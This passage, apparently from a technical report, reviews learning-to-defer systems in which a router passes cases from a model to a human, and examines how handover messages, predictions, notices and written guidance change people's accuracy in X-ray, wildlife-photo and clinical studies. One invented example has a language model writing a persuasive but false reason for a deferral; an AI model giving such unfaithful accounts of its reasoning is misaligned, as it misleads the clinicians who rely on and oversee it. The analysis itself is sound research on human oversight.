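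Records of past approvals are risky training data for a router. If a manager approves 99 of every 100 payments, a router trained to predict her answer can be 99% accurate by always predicting yes. A system that then stopped asking her would also make the one payment in 100 that she would have refused.

Some deployed agents give people little chance to make decisions once a task has started. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists six platforms whose agents are triggered by events such as a new email and often run with no human involvement during a task. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents it examined, but none for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, people can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 incidents, found that what people can see, stop and undo when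 an agent fails depends heavily on how the agent is deployed, not only on the underlying model.

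## Why choosing the right moment leaves the explanation open

A router doesn't determine what the person reads when a case arrives. The training methods described so far barely help a developer choose between a bare notice, the model's prediction and a paragraph of explanation, because of how the system loss treats the person's decision.

### A loss with no place for the message

In Mozannar and Sontag's formula, the expert's decision m depends only on the case x and the correct answer y, not on any message the system sends with the case. The training records don't include such messages either.

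Suppose two hospitals install the same classifier and the same router. One hospital shows its reader the X-ray with a line stating that the model passed the case on. The other adds the model's rejected prediction and a colored map of the regions that influenced it. Both developers calculate the loss from the same records, so both get the same number, even if the two readers respond differently to the messages. Minimizing the loss therefore can't determine which message to show. Minimizing a surrogate loss can't either, because it is calculated from the same records, and a consistency proof guarantees only the best value of the original loss.

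Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, put the message into the formula for a neighboring problem, in which a person decides whether to rely on a model. They write her final decision as M(Z, A), where Z is what she can see of the case and A is the model's message. The same step works for deferral. Let w(x) be the handover message for case x, and let acc(x, w) be the probability that the reader is right on case x after seeing message w. Counting only errors, the system loss becomes

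E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1 − acc(x, w(x))) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

and the ideal rule becomes

defer when acc(x, w(x)) ≥ max P(Y = y | x)

The reader's side of the comparison now depends on the message, while the model's side is the same as before, so the best router for one message can be wrong for another. A developer with several possible messages should first find the best one for each case, and only then compare the reader with the model.

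In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil and colleagues prove a more general version. Their system chooses an expert and a source of advice for that expert, and both can carry fees. The best expert is the one with the lowest expected cost when each is given the source that suits them best, so an expert who does worse unaided can still be the right choice. Without any sources of advice, their loss reduces to the standard one. Their experts were language models and other classifiers, so the result concerns the objective and isn't evidence of how people respond to advice.

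### The X-ray example with a message

The invented hospital deferred group B and got 912 of its 1,000 X-rays right. That total depends on the reader being right on 90% of group B, and the standard formula gives 912 regardless of what she is shown alongside the X-ray.

Suppose the message includes the model's prediction in confident wording, and the reader accepts too many of its mistakes. If her accuracy on group B falls to 78%, the system gets 582 + 234 + 60 = 876 cases right, compared with 882 for the model alone. The hospital would be paying for 300 readings and making six more errors than it would without them.

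A good briefing could have the opposite effect. Perhaps group C consists of patients whose earlier surgery makes their X-rays hard to interpret, and the briefing summarizes the operation. If this raises the reader's accuracy on group C from 55% to 75%, she becomes more accurate than the model, which gets 60%, and those X-rays should go to her too. The system would then get 582 + 270 + 75 = 927 right. But until the developer changes the router, it will keep assigning group C to the model, so nobody will read the briefing and the total will stay at 912.

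| Message | Reader on B | Reader on C | Right, old router | Best policy | Right, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 90% | 55% | 912 | defer B | 912 |
| Misleading | 78% | 55% | 876 | defer nothing | 882 |
| Good briefing on C | 90% | 75% | 912 | defer B and C | 927 |

The message also changes which X-rays the router should send first when the reader is short of time. If she can read only 100, the router should normally send her 100 from group B, where each one adds 0.10 expected correct answers. With the briefing, each X-ray in group C adds 0.15, so group C moves from last priority to first.

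The misleading message reduces the number of correct diagnoses by 36 and the briefing increases it by 15, while replacing the low-confidence rule with the ideal rule raised the same hospital's total by only 5, from 907 to 912. The accuracies are invented, so they show only that the message can matter more than the router. Experiments are needed to measure how much it matters with real people.

### Four messages about the same photographs

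Bondi, Koster and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). They objected that earlier studies had scored deferral systems on old labels from people who didn't know they were working with a model.

The task came from a conservation project in the Serengeti, where motion-triggered cameras take photographs and somebody has to decide whether each one contains an animal. About seven in ten photographs don't. In the rest, the animals may be camouflaged, distant or partly out of the frame. A group of models gave each photograph a score, and the router deferred to a person when the score fell within a certain range. On past labels, an individual person was right 96.1% of the time and the models 97.2%. A system that deferred about 1% of the photographs did better than either.

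The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 photographs, all of which the router had deferred. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers did not tell the participants that the model had deferred all 80. They had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

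| Message | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| Prediction | about 56.5% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

(The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) The 3.5-point gain from the notice alone and the overall harm from predictions were both statistically significant. Participants were right 57.8% of the time when they could see a prediction and 60.2% when they couldn't.

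Wrong predictions caused the harm. On photographs that the model had misjudged, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Participants in the other three conditions averaged 50.6% on the same photographs. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1 points.

Bondi and colleagues explain this imbalance by arguing that a prediction can only change the minds of people who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Without any message, participants agreed with the model 69.6% of the time on photographs it got right and 44.9% of the time on those it got wrong, so correct predictions had fewer people left to persuade. People also followed the prediction more when they were unsure of their own answer.

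Choosing photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them probably overstates the harm of showing its prediction. If the benefit of correct predictions and the harm of wrong ones stayed the same size, showing the prediction would break even when the model was right on about 63% of the deferred photographs. In the full test set it was right on 57.7% of them, which would make the net harm about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. This situation is typical because a router defers the cases where the model is weak, so a handover message that includes the prediction shows people the model's least reliable predictions.

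The notice had only a small benefit for the system as a whole, because the router deferred just 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs, and 3.5% of 1,297 is about 45. The notice would matter much more in a hospital that defers 30% of its cases.

Bondi and colleagues believe the notice helped because participants took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent, so this is a guess. They also doubt that the pattern of notices helping and predictions hurting would hold on other data or with more expert people. Two specialists who knew the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, and the notice helped both of them, though combining the messages had a somewhat different effect. The experiment is solid evidence that the message changes accuracy, but it doesn't establish which message a builder should send.

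### How accurate information can make a decision worse

The participants and the model in the Serengeti study tended to fail on the same photographs. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains in theory why such overlap is dangerous. It identifies conditions under which showing a person an informative signal from a model makes her decisions strictly worse. The harm arises because she and the model share information and she is mistaken about how much they share. Treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

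In an invented example, an X-ray reader must choose between two equally likely diagnoses. The patient's history points to the right one 75% of the time, her impression of the X-ray points to it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two conflict, she should follow the history, because the odds that it is right are 3 to 1, compared with about 2.3 to 1 for her impression. If she does this, she is right in 75% of all cases.

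Now the handover message adds the model's reading of the X-ray, which relies on the same features and always matches her own impression, so it gives her no new information. If she counts it as independent evidence anyway, the odds in favor of the X-ray become 2.3 × 2.3, or about 5.4 to 1, and outweigh the history. She then follows the X-ray whenever the two conflict, and her accuracy drops to 70%.

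*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also notes that earlier work on combining people and models takes the human decision function as given. The system loss rests on the same assumption. A developer who estimates acc(x, w) from experiments doesn't need a theory of why it changes, but the theory gives the developer a reason to be suspicious of messages that repeat what the reader can already see.

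### Withheld predictions and missed treatments

A larger test with professionals, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), points to a different danger. In it, 259 hospital clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes, which can occur together, are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and each has its own standard treatment. The clinicians made every decision, so this was decision support with abstentions, not deferral in the strict sense. But it tested an assumption that deferral also depends on, that a person who learns the model has declined to answer will decide as if there were no model.

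Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients. The first three came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions, one for each possible cause. The remaining 134 saw only some of the predictions, with the others replaced by a notice that "the model defers to you". Before starting, this group had to confirm that the notice meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

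The main results cover only the 28 of 135 predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding. About nine in ten of these were wrong. The table gives percentages, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from decisions made without AI.

| Measure | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62 | 50* | 55 |
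| Needed treatments missed | 31 | 41* | 42* |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40 | 55* | 41 |
| Correct diagnoses | 63 | 53* | 62 |
| Conditions missed | 39 | 44 | 46 |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments, and withholding those predictions brought the number back to its usual level. But clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, no better than when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. A hospital that penalizes missed treatments heavily in its objective would therefore see much less benefit from withholding than it would expect from the accuracy figures.

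The significance tests compare each AI condition only with the decisions made without AI. The study didn't test the 55% accuracy when wrong predictions were withheld against the 50% when they were shown, so it doesn't establish that withholding them leads to better treatment. The difference between 62% without AI and 55% with withholding was not significant, but this is weak evidence that withholding restores normal accuracy, because the confidence interval around the 55% runs from 40% to 69%.

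The choice of measure matters too. Before collecting data, the researchers registered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome. Withholding looks better on that measure, as clinicians were correct 62% of the time, against 63% without AI. The alarming result about missed treatments rests on a different measure. Still, both measures lean the same way. After the notice, clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI (46% against 39%, not a significant difference) and wrongly diagnosed conditions less often (21% against 28%).

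Clinicians may have missed more treatments with the notice because they took it as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the confirmation step. The predictions still on the screen for other conditions may also have drawn attention away from the one with the notice. Prior experience may matter too. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, missed treatments rose by 13 points with the notice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers didn't test that difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians.

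The 55% doesn't predict how a working system would perform, because the researchers used the confirmed diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and no router has those for a new patient. They hid every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those hidden. This lets them study how clinicians react to a notice separately from how good the router is, but a real router would show some wrong predictions and hide more of the helpful ones. On the predictions that both groups could see, most of them correct, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in one group and 83% in the other.

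The setting was also artificial, since clinicians filled in an online survey of about 20 minutes with no patient waiting. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that real pressure might change how much people rely on a model, and they think more training might reduce the missed treatments. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue over the nine cases could explain part of the differences from that baseline.

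The usual evaluation would have used the 62% accuracy and 31% miss rate from the cases without AI for the cases where the prediction was withheld. For the Serengeti photographs, it would have used 58.4%, but people who saw the notice achieved 61.9%. So a notice of deferral seems to help with the photographs and to increase a serious kind of error in the other setting, and neither effect could have been predicted from decisions made without the notice.

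### Effects that outlast a single message

Even acc(x, w) is a simplification, because a person's response can depend on how a message reached her and on what came before it.

In *Should I stay or should I show?*, the effect of a model's advice depended on the task. People sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time on their own and 76% with a model's prediction. On noisy photographs, a short list of likely labels raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. In follow-up studies with 545 participants, some people chose when to see the model's advice, and for others a program chose. On the same emails, people followed 96% of the advice they had asked for but only 85% of the advice they had not. On photographs there was no significant difference. A handover message always arrives unasked, so a test in which people request help may overstate how closely they will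 follow such a message.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that abstaining on some decisions changes how people use advice on others. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time, and the other had an adviser that sometimes abstained, as it had told them it would. The researchers chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so better advice can't explain the results.

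When the adviser sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing a recommendation against one's own judgement, which abstention seems to reduce for confident users. They conclude that choosing when to abstain is necessary but not sufficient, because good advice only helps people who remain willing to take it. In a hospital, two equally accurate readers could therefore react in opposite ways to the same policy, and a message about one X-ray might affect how a reader treats a later one.

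### Retraining on decisions made with the message

The developer can, however, show readers the message, record what they decide, and train the router on those decisions. The recorded m then already includes the message's effect, so the standard loss needs no extra variable.

The reply is correct about the message in use. If the misleading message cuts the reader's accuracy on group B to 78%, the new records will reflect that lower accuracy, and the retrained router will leave group B to the model. This raises the total from 876 to 882. Any hospital that knows what message it will use should collect its training decisions this way.

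But 882 is the best total possible with a bad message. Retraining fits the router to that message and doesn't test whether the message should change. The records contain no sign that the same reader would be right on 90% of group B with the old message, or that a briefing on group C could bring the total to 927. The developer might well conclude that the reader has nothing to contribute and stop asking her.

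To compare messages, the hospital needs decisions made with each one, and it needs more of them to detect smaller effects. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it would need nearly 90 decisions per message to distinguish 55% accuracy on group C from 75%. To detect a difference as small as that between 58.4% and 61.9% in the Serengeti study, it would need about 3,000 per message. Bondi and colleagues had just under 4,000.

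A reader also can't judge the same X-ray afresh after she has seen a message about it, so each reading provides evidence about only one message. Montreuil and colleagues could give every expert the same advice and record all the results because their experts were computer programs, which don't have this limitation. The hospital would also have to defer some group C cases deliberately, because the current router keeps them.

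A more ambitious version of the reply treats each combination of reader and message as a separate expert. The router then chooses among "the reader with a notice", "the reader with a briefing" and the model. This searches for a better message, but only among those the developer has listed. *Should I stay or should I show?* uses the shortest possible list, since its policy decides whether to show a fixed piece of information, not which part of it to show.

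Even with a good list, a poorly designed training loss can lead the system to the wrong choice. Montreuil and colleagues examine a natural-looking design that multiplies one term for the choice of expert by another for the choice of advice, and they prove that it isn't consistent. In their example, one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the other has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert with no advice. But one version of the loss ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second. Bad advice that nobody would send can still lead the system to reject the best expert. Giving each combination of expert and advice its own score avoids this problem.

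Retraining also changes the system whose messages the reader is responding to. Mozannar and colleagues observe that people should trust the same message less if it comes from a model with a high error rate, so the wording alone can't determine the response. A person's reliance depends on her mental model of the system, which she builds from descriptions and experience. When the developer retrains the model or the router, her mental model becomes outdated, and so do the decisions she based on it. The hospital can collect new decisions and retrain again, but the consistency results don't guarantee that this cycle will reach a stable point, because they assume that the expert's behavior stays the same while the router learns.

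### A useful explanation can be false

A hospital that does all of this and finds an explanation that raises the reader's accuracy still doesn't know whether the explanation is true.

Say the router has learned to defer X-rays from portable scanners, because past readers did better than the model on those. A language model writes the handover messages, and for one X-ray it writes that the system deferred the case because of a faint shadow in the left lung. The reader searches the lungs more carefully than usual. With messages like this, her accuracy on deferred cases rises from 90% to 93%. The messages are useful, but they give a false reason for the deferral. A message that named the portable scanner would be true but might not help her.

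This example involves three separate properties. Timing is about whether the person or the model should decide the case. Usefulness is about whether the message improves the person's decision. Faithfulness is about whether the message correctly describes what led the model or router to its output. The system loss measures timing, and adding w makes it measure usefulness too, but it still doesn't measure faithfulness. The reason is similar to the argument about the two hospitals. A second router could respond to the shadow instead of the scanner and still defer exactly the same X-rays. With the same messages and the same reader, both systems would have the same loss, even though the explanation would be true of only one router.

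Accurate information isn't necessarily useful either, as both experiments show. The predictions shown with the Serengeti photographs correctly reported the model's output, but they still lowered people's accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues' notice was also accurate, but clinicians who saw it missed more treatments than they did without AI.

Usefulness and faithfulness need different tests. To measure usefulness, a hospital has to show the message to readers and compare their decisions with the correct answers, but it doesn't have to look inside the router. A developer could check faithfulness in the scanner example without readers or a diagnosis, by changing only the scanner label, then removing only the shadow, and seeing which change affects the router's score.

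Even a hospital that cares only about accuracy has a practical reason to run the second test. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people may overestimate a model whose explanations are unfaithful, or become unfaithful when the data change. If the hospital replaces its portable scanners, the router may stop deferring the X-rays that the reader used to catch. The messages on the cases it still defers would continue to mention shadows, and she would have no reason to suspect a change.

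## Preparing what the person receives

The developer chooses one or more of five kinds of content to show on the reader's screen when the router passes her a case. The table gives an example of each for an invented chest X-ray.

| Content | Example | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | "The model has passed this X-ray to you." | She looks more carefully | She treats it as a hint about the answer |
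| Reason for deferral | "Readers do better than the model on portable X-rays." | She learns where the model is weak | The reason is false or distracts her |
| Prediction | "Pneumonia, 58%." | It corrects some of her mistakes | She adopts the model's mistakes |
| Evidence without a verdict | An older X-ray beside the new one | She gains facts she lacked | The selection favors one answer |
| Written summary | "Lung surgery in 2019, three days of fever." | She reads less of the record | It omits or invents a detail |

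Even the bare notice needs testing. It helped people judge the Serengeti photographs in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more treatments with it than without AI.

It is easy to give the wrong reason for a deferral, because the router compares the model with the person. In the first invented example, the model had an 88% chance of being right about the rare skin condition, and the router sent the case to the dermatologist because she had a 97% chance. Telling her "The model was unsure" would have been misleading, and she might have looked for a difficulty that didn't exist.

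A prediction should come with the model's accuracy on deferred cases. In the invented hospital, the model is right on 88% of all X-rays but only 80% of group B, the group the router defers. Quoting 88% would be truthful but would encourage the reader to trust the prediction too much.

When the system gives the person evidence without a verdict, the evidence is most useful if it is new to her. Text that describes what she can already see may lead her to count the same evidence twice. A one-sided selection of evidence works like a verdict, for instance if the message lists three signs of pneumonia and nothing against it.

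A written summary saves time only if the person receiving it doesn't have to check all of it. When a language model writes the summary, linking each statement to the original record at least makes checking quick.

### Learning to guide

*Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) objects that deferral leaves people without help on exactly the hard cases. It proposes learning to guide, in which the person makes every decision and the model supplies a short text about the relevant features of the case. For an X-ray, the text describes visible signs and leaves the diagnosis to the person. This is decision support rather than deferral, but a deferral system could attach the same kind of text to the cases it passes on.

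The difficulty is that a general language model doesn't know which descriptions help a particular expert, and she has time to rate only a few. Their procedure, SLOG (Surrogate-based Learning to Guide), stretches those few ratings:

1. The language model writes a text for each of a small set of X-rays. It also produces z, a list of numbers that represents the text internally.
2. The expert gives each text a score for how well it supports a decision.
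3. The developer trains a small surrogate model, s, to predict her score from z.
4. The developer freezes s and adjusts the language model to minimize its ordinary training loss plus λ times the average of −s(z).
5. The cycle repeats with new texts and a new surrogate, because adjusting the language model changes what z means.

In step 4, the ordinary loss keeps the text sensible, and the second term rewards text that the surrogate predicts the expert will like. The setting λ balances the two. If λ is too high, the language model may produce text that the surrogate scores highly but the expert would reject.

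The 2023 test covered only step 3 and used no expert ratings. Banerjee and colleagues derived the scores from existing X-ray reports. Each condition added 1 to the score if it was listed as present, subtracted 1 if it was listed as absent, and added 0 if the report was unclear or didn't mention it. This is a strange measure of usefulness, since a report that rules out pneumonia scores lower than one that doesn't mention it. A language model trained toward this score would learn to report more disease.

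The surrogate's typical error on 1,627 test reports was 0.1828, which the paper compares with a variance of 0.1817 in the scores. If 0.1817 is a variance, the surrogate accounts for about 82% of the variation. If it is a standard deviation, the surrogate does no better than guessing the average score every time. In either case, the test measured how well one model predicts label-based scores, not the quality of any new text or anyone's decisions. Banerjee and colleagues left a proper evaluation of the guidance to later work.

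*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) criticizes SLOG because adjusting a large model is expensive. The paper's own system prompts a model that handles both images and text to write arguments for and against each possible decision. This guards against one-sided evidence but gives the person deciding more to read.

### Guided deferral

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, added written guidance to a system that defers. The system read radiologists' reports on lower-spine scans to detect three kinds of narrowing at six levels. The main dataset had 100 reports, giving 1,800 yes-or-no questions. The answer was no for about 95% of them.

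They started with an open model with 70 billion parameters. For each training question, the model wrote the best reason to think the narrowing was present, the best reason to think it was absent, a conclusion and a probability. A filter rejected answers that were illogical, were long-winded or contradicted the known label. They then trained a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, on the remaining answers so that a hospital could run it on modest hardware without sending patient data elsewhere. Finally, they trained a small network to predict the label from that model's internal numbers.

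The system therefore has two probabilities for each question, one that the language model writes and one from the small network. It averages them to make its prediction. In the pilot study, the system deferred the questions on which the small network's probability was closest to 0.5.

On the 540 test questions, the written probability had a calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the small network's probability. The paper's sample guidance ends with the written probability, a 60% chance of narrowing, so the person sees the less trustworthy number. A builder who copies this design should replace the written probability with the network's or leave it out.

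In the pilot, twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, answered the 30 most uncertain test questions. They first learned about the task and how well the model had done on other reports. If a participant's answer matched the model's, the next question appeared. Otherwise, the participant saw the guidance and could keep or change the answer.

All 20 participants became more accurate after guidance, and their average accuracy was higher than the model's. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the model was right, more than chance would explain. This suggests that the reasons for and against helped them judge the model, which a prediction alone wouldn't do.

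However, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the text of the guidance. Guidance appeared only after a participant disagreed with the model, so on a yes-or-no question its appearance revealed the model's answer. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 38% of questions, and the model is right in 63% of those disagreements. A participant who switched every time would rise from 70% to 80% without reading the guidance. To isolate the text's effect, Strong and colleagues would have needed a group that saw only a notice of disagreement.

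The design also never helps when the person and the model make the same mistake. But asking for her answer first gives the hospital a record of what she would have decided without guidance, which is useful for later testing.

### Guidance as a third option for the router

Guidance helps on some cases and hurts on others, so Sun and colleagues let the router decide whether to show it. Using two-stage training, they taught the router to choose, for each condition on each X-ray, among the classifier, an unguided reader and a reader who also saw the AI output.

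The study's main dataset, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays that radiologists read with and without AI assistance. The study used the 14 conditions that the AI covered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with results for two larger datasets below.

| Dataset | Best without routing | Router with two options | Router with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
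| CheXpert | 91.0 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| VinDr-CXR | 94.0 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

On Collab-CXR, the system deferred 38.2% of cases. The best option without routing was to give readers the AI output for every case, and adding the router removed about two thirds of the remaining errors.

For these figures, the researchers pooled radiologists' answers into a single expert, because different combinations of up to ten radiologists had read each X-ray, which left too little data to learn each one's strengths. A hospital can't hand a case to that pooled expert, and one tired radiologist at night may respond to guidance quite differently.

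The router also learned less about patients than its accuracy suggests. A version whose only input was the name of the condition reached 97.5% too, and adding the image didn't help. It works like a fixed list, which might send every fracture question to a guided reader and every enlarged-heart question to the model. If the list assigns even one condition to people, someone has to open every X-ray. The 38.2% is therefore a poor guide to how much reading the hospital would save.

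The two-option router's 92.0% is suspiciously low. The model and the unguided readers had nearly the same average accuracy, but the model was clearly better on some conditions, so the readers must have been better on others. A list that assigned each condition to the better of the two should beat both averages. Sun and colleagues suspect that their two-option router overfitted the small dataset. Some of the third option's 5.5-point advantage may therefore come from poor training of the two-option router.

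The larger datasets don't settle the question because they contain no readings with AI assistance. The researchers simulated both the model and the guided reader by flipping correct answers at a rate that depended on the condition. They usually set the guided reader's accuracy between the model's and the unguided reader's. That usually made either the model or the unguided reader the better option, so it is hard to see how the guided reader added 3.8 points on CheXpert.

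The guidance in Collab-CXR was the AI's output, with no explanation. The study is evidence for withholding a prediction where it does harm, but it leaves open whether a written explanation would do better. The study also found that a simple network trained to predict whether each option would be right beat a formal surrogate loss from the deferral literature, which reached at most 94.4%.

### Choosing the expert and the advice together

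When a hospital has several readers and several sources of information, the ideal rule of Montreuil and colleagues compares every pairing of expert j and source k on

expected loss of j with k + βⱼ + γₖ

where βⱼ is the expert's fee and γₖ the fee for the source. "No advice" is one of the sources and has no fee. The system chooses the pair with the lowest total before it sees what the advice contains.

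In this invented example, the source is an older report that costs 0.05 to retrieve. The general reader's fee is 0.05 and the specialist's is 0.15.

| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| General reader | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.22 |
| Specialist | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.14 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.34 |

The best choice is to send the case to the general reader with the report, because the report prevents 18 of her errors per 100 cases and only one of the specialist's. A router that doesn't account for the effect of advice would send the case to the specialist.

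As the previous section mentioned, multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice can lead the system to the wrong expert. The flaw lies in the advice part. For an expert who costs u without advice and v with it, one version of that part is

u · exp(−t) + v · exp(t)

where a positive score t means "get the advice". Take an expert with costs of 0.10 and 0.90. A very negative t would nearly remove the 0.90, but it would also inflate the 0.10. The best compromise has exp(t) = 1/3, which gives 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.60. For an expert who costs 0.20 either way, the best t is 0 and the result is 0.40.

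The router therefore prefers the second expert, because the smooth loss can't fully ignore the 0.90 even though the system would never pay it.

Few training records show what every expert would decide with every source. Montreuil and colleagues make better use of incomplete records by choosing one expert without advice as a reference, since the records always include that expert's result. Suppose the reference is wrong on 20% of cases. If another pairing of expert and source is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, that pairing's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. The system can learn the reference's error rate from every record, and needs the fewer records that also show the other pairing's result only to learn the 10% and 60%.

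No people took part in the experiments. In one, three language models checked factual claims, with retrieved passages as the advice. In the other, three fraud classifiers could receive extra details about a transaction for a fee. When training included every source, the new method had the lowest average loss at every advice fee, but the margins were small. On the claims, for example, its average loss was 0.576, against 0.584 for a method trained with a loss that scores each expert-and-source pair separately.

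### Handing over an agent's unfinished work

When an agent stops partway through a task to ask a person a question, it may already have edited files, sent messages and tried several approaches. The person then has to find out what state things are in.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes giving the person a package with the original request, the conversation, any partial results and the state of the task when it failed. A written summary explains what the agent was attempting, why it needed help and which trigger caused the handover. The paper argues that this openness is crucial for trust. But a person can trust a fluent account that is wrong, so trust doesn't show that the package works.

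Commercial products already pass on some of this material. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation and relevant variables to a human representative, and how Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. It found no test of whether the representative understood the situation afterwards, in these examples or a similar one from Salesforce.

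*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is a draft standard for recording such exchanges. It requires that a deliberate decision to abstain be distinguishable from a timeout or a crash. This matters to the person who takes over, because a crashed agent may have left an action half done. The draft also lets a reviewer mark whether she refined the agent's decision or replaced it, and a developer could use that mark to tell bad wording from bad judgement. The draft's evaluation plan includes security and whether auditors can reconstruct events, but not whether the recipient makes better decisions. All of these packages are best treated as untested designs.

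When an agent has stopped for lack of permission, a summary may not make clear that the action is forbidden. "Payment is ready, finance would normally approve" and "Do not pay until the finance manager approves" could describe the same situation, but only the second clearly forbids paying. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a test for this problem in which one language model reviews a request with a known obstacle, another writes the handover, and a third chooses an action without access to the full policy. A company could run the same test on its staff by giving them only the handover and asking what they are allowed to do next.

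The most detailed measurements concern models that take over from other models. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through real software repairs and gave the work to a stronger or weaker model. They did about 58,000 runs in total, using one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT models. The receiving model always got the edited files, along with the full record of the earlier work, a summary of it, or nothing else. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

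| What the receiver got | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the receiver | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| No handover, strong model throughout | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

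Strong models that took over from a weaker model did best when they received no account of its work, while weak models that took over from a stronger one did worst without an account. Even the leftover files seem to have held the strong models back, since they solved 4 to 7 points more when they worked from the original task. For the Claude pair, continuing from the full record cost an average of $1.61 per task, while restarting with the strong model cost $0.90, including the abandoned attempt.

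Ganz and colleagues suggest that a strong model may anchor on the weaker one's mistakes. A human engineer might do the same, or might skim the record and discard it, and these runs don't show which. But they are a good reason for a builder to include two extra conditions in any trial with people: one where the person gets the files without the agent's account, and one where she starts again from the original request.

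### Teaching people before the first case arrives

Some information is better taught once, before the reader starts, than repeated in every message. If the model is weak on portable X-rays, for example, the hospital can teach her this in advance. Mozannar and colleagues designed this kind of training in 2021 for people who choose whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it.

Each lesson has four stages. The person works through an example, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have relied on the AI. Next she sees two contrasting examples that show where the lesson stops applying, along with keywords for the topic. Finally she writes the lesson in her own words as a rule, which she can consult later.

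To choose the examples, the researchers simulated a learner who handles each new case like the most similar examples she has seen, and follows her old habits when no example is similar enough. An algorithm adds one example at a time, always the one that most reduces the simulated learner's errors. If the learner never applies a lesson too broadly, her errors are at most 63% of those under the best possible set of examples plus 37% of those with no teaching. If the best set would cut 100 errors to 40, the algorithm's set would leave at most about 62.

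They tested the course on 150 online workers who answered questions about short passages, 50 in each of three groups. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group took the course, which had nine examples. A second learned from examples that highlighted the words that mattered most, a common type of explanation. The third had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

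| | Full course | Highlighted words | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Seconds per question | 36 | 41 | 37 |

People who took the course chose better which questions to answer themselves, but they also left more questions to the AI when it was wrong, and their overall score barely changed. The group that didn't take the course had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer, so the comparison understates how much the course taught.

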